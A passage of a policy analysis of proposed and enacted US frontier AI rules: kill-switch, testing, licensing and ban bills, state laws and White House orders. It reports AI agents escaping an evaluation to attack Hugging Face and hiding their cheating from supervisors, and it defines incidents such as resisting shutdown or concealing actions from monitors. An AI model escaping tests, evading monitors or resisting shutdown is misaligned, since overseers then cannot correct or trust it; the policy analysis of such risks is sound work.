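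The bill is less clear about whether it covers the unreleased models of a company that already has a product on sale. The definition of "covered technology" depends only on the cost of computing, and the company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". On that reading, OpenAI would need an off switch for a model it was still testing. But the conditions for covering a company all refer back to "such technology", which suggests that each model has to meet them separately, and a model that isn't on sale would not meet them. The Department could settle this, since the bill requires it to revise both definitions within 90 days and then every year. These revisions also make the coverage easier to adjust than in S. 2938. Adjustments may be needed because the threshold is set in dollars. If the price of cloud computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before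 reaching $100 million.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. The Department would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, which matter if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The mandatory rule would be due 90 days after enactment and the Department's voluntary standards for shutting a model down after 180 days, so companies could have to build their shutdown controls before the standards were published.

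#### When the government could use it

Under the kill switch bill from Reps Lieu and Moran, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". This is narrower than two descriptions of the bill suggest. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power to shut down or slow models that the government "deems too dangerous", and the announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), referred to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

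One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with an instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, none of which has to hurt anyone. A model that hid a single action from its monitor would qualify, although the order would have to be proportionate. The power can therefore be used quite early, before a model's misbehavior has done any harm. But it would not be available in time against a model that could help someone build a weapon and has behaved well so far. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order might apply in that kind of case.

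The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Some exclusion makes sense, because companies would otherwise have to report every simulated escape they set up, and they might run fewer tests. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so it is doubtful whether the bill would cover the incident its sponsors used to promote it. The government could argue that the red-teaming ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

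The dates may explain the problem, since the text on Lieu's website is marked July 13 and OpenAI didn't disclose the attack until July 21. Limiting the exclusion to incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment would fix the problem.

#### What an order would do

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The Department would verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Department could also issue subpoenas and conduct investigations.

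If the Secretary issued an order on June 1, the company would have until June 3 to ask for reconsideration. If it asked on June 3, the Secretary would have until June 8 to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force while the company waited. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., by July 31. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't say what the company must do to have it lifted. The FRONTIER Act protects developers better on this point, because its orders lapse unless the Secretary renews them with new findings.

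The listed actions all concern running a model, not training one. An order to stop running a model altogether would also stop its reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to attempt its tasks. But the company could start training a successor the same day. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary might try to order more, but a court would probably want clearer statutory language before letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down a company's research.

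A shutdown switch also works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. If a model attacks other computers from its developer's own servers, the developer can turn it off there. The switch doesn't control copies made elsewhere by the model itself or by a thief, or copies of a model whose weights the developer has published. The bill seems designed for hosted models. Lieu made a similar distinction in an August interview carried in CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), where he said that advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks.

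Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earned just enough to be covered could owe a year's revenue from its models after 25 days. Companies would owe nothing for trivial or technical violations they fixed within 30 days of discovering them.

The bill would do little to slow a company whose models work as intended, which its supporters consider an advantage. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", in a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The comparison holds for the hosted models the bill was written for, but it is weaker for models in the laboratory, because the bill may not require a means of shutting them down.

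Governments that rely on American models may see the switch differently. Politico noted that, according to a report from the same week, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted American diplomats to counter talk of a U.S. "kill switch", after the White House abruptly restricted new models. The bill would make such a power explicit but tie its use to particular incidents.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. By mid-September, Solender reported, House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the election. That left only the final weeks of this Congress to pass the bill.

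### Federal evaluators and limits on growth under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would cover more of a model's life cycle than either of those bills. Its sponsors are Rep. Sara Jacobs of California and Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of a full discussion draft on December 2. The sponsors have not yet introduced it as a bill.

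The outline's main elements resemble the FRONTIER Act's. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks and incident reporting for "frontier labs", civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement doesn't specify the size of the penalties or the threshold for counting as a frontier lab.

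The December draft goes further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with four outside groups in November, but under the draft the evaluators would work for the government and the company couldn't turn them away. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

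The SAFE AI Act differs significantly from S. 2938 in requiring testing before internal use. Under S. 2938, the government could ask for a model's weights at any time, but a developer could give the model to its own researchers without waiting for anyone. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company would have to let evaluators examine a new model before using it to help build the next one. The consequences of failing the tests are less certain. Hashim and colleagues describe the Secretary's ordinary blocking power as a power over release. If it covers only release, a model that failed could remain in use inside the company unless it broke a federal standard or was dangerous enough for an emergency order.

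The sponsors describe the proposal in different ways. Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use", which describes a check before release. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments", and a check before release would come too late to prevent that.

The draft also deals directly with the pace of development, and Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to do so. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A bound on inputs might cap the computing used for a training run. A bound on growth might require a developer to strengthen its security before building a model that scored far above its predecessor on a hacking test. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful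 human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and so restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that can then do the same.

This would let CAISI set limits but wouldn't itself set any. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so an administration that opposed slowing AI down could choose never to use the power. Under the quoted wording, the companies "specify" the bounds, so the effect would also depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject loose ones. Even so, a company that had promised to keep to a certain rate of growth would be breaking the law if it went faster, which isn't true under any of the other testing bills.

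To set a sensible bound, officials would need to know how fast models are improving and how much of the development work AI is doing. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would provide some of that information by directing CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The tracking would not slow development, but without it CAISI would have to rely heavily on the companies' own figures.

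The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the bill's wording, Hugging Face, for example, might recover its losses from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Because this liability doesn't depend on a model's release, companies would have a financial reason to contain their models during training and testing, even before any evaluator examined them.

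Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If it became law on July 1, 2027, the testing and the limits on growth would begin at the start of 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. The emergency power would be available almost immediately. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to write standards and find enough skilled people to put inside every major developer. But Congress could start the simpler duties sooner, as the FRONTIER Act does with incident reports.

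### Approval before release, or a power to block it

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act in the same week as the SAFE AI Act draft. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organizations to examine models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use government staff.

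Requiring approval is stricter than giving officials a power to block, even if they apply the same safety standard. If officials do nothing, the model stays unreleased under an approval rule but goes on sale under a power to block. An understaffed agency would therefore cause long delays if approval were required, and let dangerous models through if it only had a power to block. The SAFE AI Act is somewhere between the two, because a model would at least have to wait for its tests.

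In September, a group of senators was discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

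The bill would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take precautions against harming others. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Because design happens long before release, this duty would apply during development. It would have no fixed effect on the schedule, since each company would decide how much care was enough and find out later whether a court or regulator agreed. The duty would also be easier to satisfy than a requirement to actually prevent those risks, because a company could show that it had worked hard on safety even if its model turned out to be dangerous. The reported terms included no penalty, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

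Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week, but they do not appear to have done so. Four days after that report, Stan noted that no text had been published. In December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, and listed none from Thune, Cruz or Klobuchar. Cruz had said in September that his committee, where S. 2938 was waiting, might hold a markup. He had canceled one before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Thune and Cruz will lose their current posts when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so new leaders would have to bring any agreement to a vote.

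### The proposals compared

The table compares these proposals with the July text of the FRONTIER Act and with a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may differ from the July text. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version would let the government block dangerous models but would still set no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

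In the table, "report" means a developer must give information to the government or the public, and "test" means outsiders examine the model or the developer's precautions. "Approval" means an official must agree first, and "stop" means an official can order a halt or the law forbids the activity. A dash means the bill text or published accounts describe no specific duty at that stage.

| Proposal | Training | Internal use | Release |
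|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Report; test for the largest developers; emergency stop | Report; test for the largest developers; emergency stop | Report; test for the largest developers; emergency stop |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Report and test, but no power to stop | Report and test, but no power to stop | Report and test; no release without taking part |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | — | Unclear for companies with a product on sale; otherwise none | Report; stop after an incident |
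| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Possible limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs | Test | Report; test; stop |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | — | — | Test; approval |
| Senate talks (September) | Duty of care in design | — | Stop; testing still in dispute |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Stop, for superintelligence | Stop, for superintelligence | Stop, for superintelligence |

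## What would a legal pause or ban on development involve?

A legal ban has to define the systems that companies may not build, and a pause also needs a condition for ending it. The most sweeping proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), includes both a ban and a pause. Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX), chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, as well as ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

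The permanent ban may not cover any model on sale in late 2026, but the ban on precursor traits, read literally, would cover most of the best ones.

### The permanent ban on superintelligence

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks. The second covers any system that can plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill bans both building and deploying such a system.

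Whether a model on sale today beats human performance depends on which humans the law uses for comparison. Few adults can write working software, draft a contract and translate between dozens of languages, and the best models can do all three. They may already outperform an ordinary adult, but it is less clear whether they outperform the leading expert in each field. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that by September OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. But people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on how AI is used to build AI. A court would also need a list of domains before it could decide what "most" of them means, and no agreed list exists, so translation could count as one domain or as fifty.

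The sponsors' first version was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's announcement on September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That wording would be very hard to reconcile with keeping today's strongest models on sale. The accounts of the introduced text refer only to exceeding human performance, so the sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition.

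No model on sale has shown that it could destroy or disempower humanity. Even the Hugging Face attack, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), was an attack on one company. Nobody can directly test a model's ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities, such as how well the model hacks, persuades people or acquires money. They would also have to decide whether a "system" means one copy of a model or thousands working together, since the group may be able to do things that a single copy can't.

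### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems that show warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", because a ban that applied only once a system could overpower humanity would probably come too late to enforce. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the term covers anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six such traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill counts internal use as deployment.

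Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of the six traits:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Hacking is the easiest trait to judge. OpenAI says its Astra model has met its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, so Astra very probably has this trait.

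Models also do a good deal of AI research. GovAI reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Those systems have the trait if "automate" means doing part of the work, but not yet if it means doing all of it.

The words "greatly accelerate" are harder to apply. METR, one of the outside groups examining OpenAI's models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the uncertainty was large, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. At the central estimate, AI would therefore be making research go at least 1.5 times as fast. Many people would call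 that a great acceleration, but a defense lawyer could reasonably argue that it isn't.

Almost any chatbot would meet the deception criterion, if only because a user can ask it for a convincing lie. Read literally, the criterion would also cover a program that bluffs at poker. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went further. According to Axios, they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to each other that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. They were running in a test with reduced safeguards, but the bill would also cover models in testing.

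Whether an AI agent can modify itself depends on what counts as a function. An agent can often rewrite its stored notes and instructions, which changes how it behaves later. It normally can't change its weights if they stay on the developer's servers, but an agent running on an open-weight model could fine-tune a copy of itself if it had enough hardware.

For weapons, the result depends on the baseline used to measure a model's help. Any model that explains college chemistry gives some help to a person who knows none, but it may give very little to a trained chemist with a library. Because the bill's reported wording refers to a model's "capacity" to provide "uplift", a developer that had trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons might still be in violation. The knowledge would remain in the weights, and someone might find a way around the refusals.

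#### Would the bill outlaw models already on sale?

Reason objects that the bill would criminalize existing AI, relying partly on the sponsors' September press release. The release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, and a model needs only one to be covered.

The objection seems right about the wording that Reason quotes. The sponsors' best defense is probably the phrase "could lead to". A court could hold that a listed trait counts only if it is strong enough to lead toward superintelligence, which would at least exempt the poker program. But Astra's hacking and Anthropic's automated research are not trivial examples, so this reading might not exempt the most commercially important models.

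Another possible defense is that the sponsors meant companies to repair their models. Under their September summary, the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, whereas superintelligence would have to be destroyed. That policy would make sense, but the ban on possession would need an exception for the repair period. Otherwise a company would be breaking the law while it repaired its model.

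Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered Reason directly. The closest thing to a reply came two months earlier, when Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That is a fair answer to a complaint about the pause, which applies only above a compute threshold, but it doesn't address the precursor traits.

### What the pause would stop, and who could end it

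The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would therefore stop even companies well behind the leaders, but a hospital could still train a small model to read scans.

Stan describes the pause as applying to "work on" these systems, which leaves it unclear how the pause would affect existing products. If "work" includes fine-tuning, a developer might be unable to fix a security fault in a model it was already selling. A practical pause would need an exception for repairs. It would also need to stop developers from calling an upgrade a repair, which is difficult when the same fine-tuning run can do both.

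The pause would start immediately, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. It has no fixed end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' September summary also mentioned a process for reviewing models.

To meet that condition, Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. The department would then have to hire experts and write its rules, and federal agencies often take more than a year to finish a major rule. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open and another two to get a Senate-confirmed director.

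The president would probably have the most control over how long the pause lasted. A president who disliked it could fill the posts quickly and approve a short, permissive set of rules, while one who supported it could leave senior jobs empty for years. President Trump would presumably want it over quickly, since he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. A Senate that wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm his nominee.

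"Fully staffed" is also a strange test, because every large department has vacancies. A developer could sue, arguing that the department had enough staff to do its job, or a safety group could sue, arguing that it didn't. A simpler law would name an official who must certify that the condition has been met, or list the specific rules that must be in force.

### Plans, charters and approval

Stan reports that once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The charter would give permission to the company itself, while the other requirements apply to its individual models. Roll Call describes rules under which companies would submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment.

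The review of plans would come earlier than any check in the testing bills. A developer that wanted to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one, for example, would have to tell the department before starting. Officials could prevent the run or make it smaller if they had the power to reject the plan. Otherwise, the requirement would work more like the FRONTIER Act's registration statement and take the developer little time. The reported wording mentions approval only at release, though calling it "final" suggests that the department might also give approval at earlier stages.

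Requiring approval before release would resemble the MONITOR Act. That requirement alone would let a developer start on its next model while waiting for approval. The department would have considerably more influence over the pace of development if it could also reject developers' plans.

### The penalties

A person who violated the bans or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors' summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's maximum prison term is 10 years and applies only to willful violations of an emergency order.

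The Sanders–Casar bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, according to Reason, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to build a banned system. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. For example, an engineering manager might read test results suggesting that a half-trained model could automate much of the company's research, but let training continue because the results are uncertain. That manager could be guilty even with no interest in superintelligence.

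The ban on funding and possession extends the legal risk to people outside the laboratory. An investor might be liable for financing a training run, and a university for keeping a downloaded open-weight model. With penalties this severe, people would probably avoid anything close to what is banned, so a vague definition would deter some work that the sponsors never meant to ban. Supporters might welcome some of that caution, at least at the largest companies.

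### Who supports the bill

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, also supports the bill and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Their support is informative because the bill would restrict their employers, though a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

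Some people who want strong AI regulation don't support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach" and had earlier urged an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. He was writing on the day the bill was announced, before its full text was out. The permanent ban applies to superintelligence and not to all advanced AI, which may answer some of his concern. A later Congress could also repeal the ban.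 The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on getting them.

### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He said the ban would last until there was better control of the situation, so he seems to have meant a temporary one.

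Casar has so far offered only an outline. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That bill is little help because, according to Reason, it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill could copy the precursor trait about automating or accelerating research, but it would have the same ambiguities.

The AI Security Institute distinguishes the growing delegation of research to AI from full automation with no human intervention, which is what people often mean by recursive self-improvement. A ban on full automation alone would not affect current practice. It would also be easy to evade, because a company could have one employee approve the system's decisions without understanding them. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify what the employee must do, such as choose the experiments or review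 changes to a training run.

Congress could instead limit the share of research that AI does, but the law would have to specify how to measure that share. If an AI agent runs 900 small experiments and a person designs the 10 that matter, AI did nearly all the work by number of experiments but perhaps very little by importance. The law would also need to distinguish research from ordinary programming, since an engineer who accepts a line of code suggested by AI is using AI to build AI.

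A third approach would limit the resulting speed. Anthropic's safety policy, summarized in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, contains a possible model. The company's threshold is met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. This is much more precise than "greatly accelerate", but still hard to measure. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times spans the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. This disagreement would matter a lot if crossing the threshold were a crime.

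A ban on AI-driven research would restrict how companies develop models, but they could keep building more capable ones with human researchers. If METR's central estimate is right and AI accounts for most of the speed-up, removing AI's contribution would cut Anthropic's rate of improvement from about twice the earlier rate to less than 1.5 times that rate. This substantial slowdown would not necessarily make the resulting models safer.

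### Stopping the data centers instead

Sanders has also proposed limiting the supply of computing power. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him.

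The halt would cover upgrades as well as new buildings. It would last until a later law "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists what that law should do: require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

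Congress would therefore decide when this moratorium ends, whereas the executive branch could largely decide when the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act ends. The list of conditions would carry little legal weight, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could ignore the list and end the moratorium with a one-sentence law. But 41 senators could block that law with a filibuster, and the president could veto it.

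A moratorium's effect on the pace of development would be indirect and probably slow to appear. Developers could keep using their existing data centers, and a company short of computing power could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the same chips. The ban on upgrades might matter sooner than the ban on construction if it stopped companies from replacing old chips with faster ones. Unlike a compute threshold, a moratorium would apply regardless of use, so it would delay a data center meant for running small medical models as well as one meant for a frontier training run.

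## What rules bind developers now, and would a federal law replace them?

As of early December 2026, the main American rules on how companies build frontier models come from the states. California's law is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary agreements, apart from one binding order against Anthropic in June. None of these measures limits the pace of development. Whether a federal law would replace the state laws depends on its preemption clause. The sponsors of the leading House bill have rewritten theirs twice since June.

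### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply above 10^26 operations, and the sponsors of the federal bills borrowed heavily from them. Their basic duties are much the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds only modest differences between the three. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

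Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also adopted California's definition of a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

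That revenue test exempts some companies that the federal FRONTIER Act would cover. The company in the earlier example, with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years, would not need a framework in California or New York.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, the first such duty in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the audit and framework requirements do not start until January 1, 2028, a year after the law's whistleblower and disclosure duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

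The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so the state can regulate a company that does all its training in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer could avoid the law by keeping its model out of New York, but few would give up the state's customers. Writing one framework that satisfies all three states is also much easier than writing three. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore considers the three states' laws a de facto national standard.

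A developer can satisfy that standard without slowing down. The state laws don't require approval for a training run or a release, and they let the developer choose its own risk thresholds. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026, first published by Lawfare) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI write a better one.

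The reporting duties may also miss some of the incidents that worry Congress. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face. Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time, and it is doubtful whether it required a report.

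### What the White House has done

President Trump's first major step on this subject was an order, signed on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct government lawyers to sue. This one also threatened to withhold federal funds, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The White House also pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah to hold back on AI legislation. New York still finished its law in March, and Illinois enacted one in July.

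Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. Bullock describes a program, led by the National Security Agency, that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Mitchell, in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks companies to give the government 30 days with a model. A company that agreed might release its model a month later than planned. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

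Ten days later, the administration imposed something very close to a license on one company. Its export control order, which Bullock dates to June 12, led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for all its users. Mills reports that the Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

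The episode showed that the executive branch can already stop or reverse a release without a new law. Whether it can do so legally and fairly is less clear. Bullock points out that the powers were not designed for frontier models and that Anthropic received no due process, and he argues that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper procedure. The order did not stop Anthropic from training models. But export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a broad enough order could bar a developer's foreign researchers from its models and slow its work considerably.

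The most recent measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on September 29. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Trump did in his speech to the United Nations. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an order signed the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change AI's legal definition.

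On December 3, the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies would therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but the auditors would start work before the standards existed. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment but no fine.

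| Measure | Date | Voluntary or binding | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding | Incidental |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Binding | Incidental |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Binding | Incidental |
| Order against state AI laws | December 11, 2025 | Binds federal agencies, not developers | None |
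| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | May delay a release by 30 days |
| Export license requirement | June 12, 2026 | Binding on Anthropic | Cut off access to a released model; no limit on training |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026; first deadline December 31 | Voluntary | Incidental |

### How development became a federal matter

The early attempts at preemption covered both development and deployment. In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to block all state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. House Republicans then tried and failed to add it to the annual defense bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

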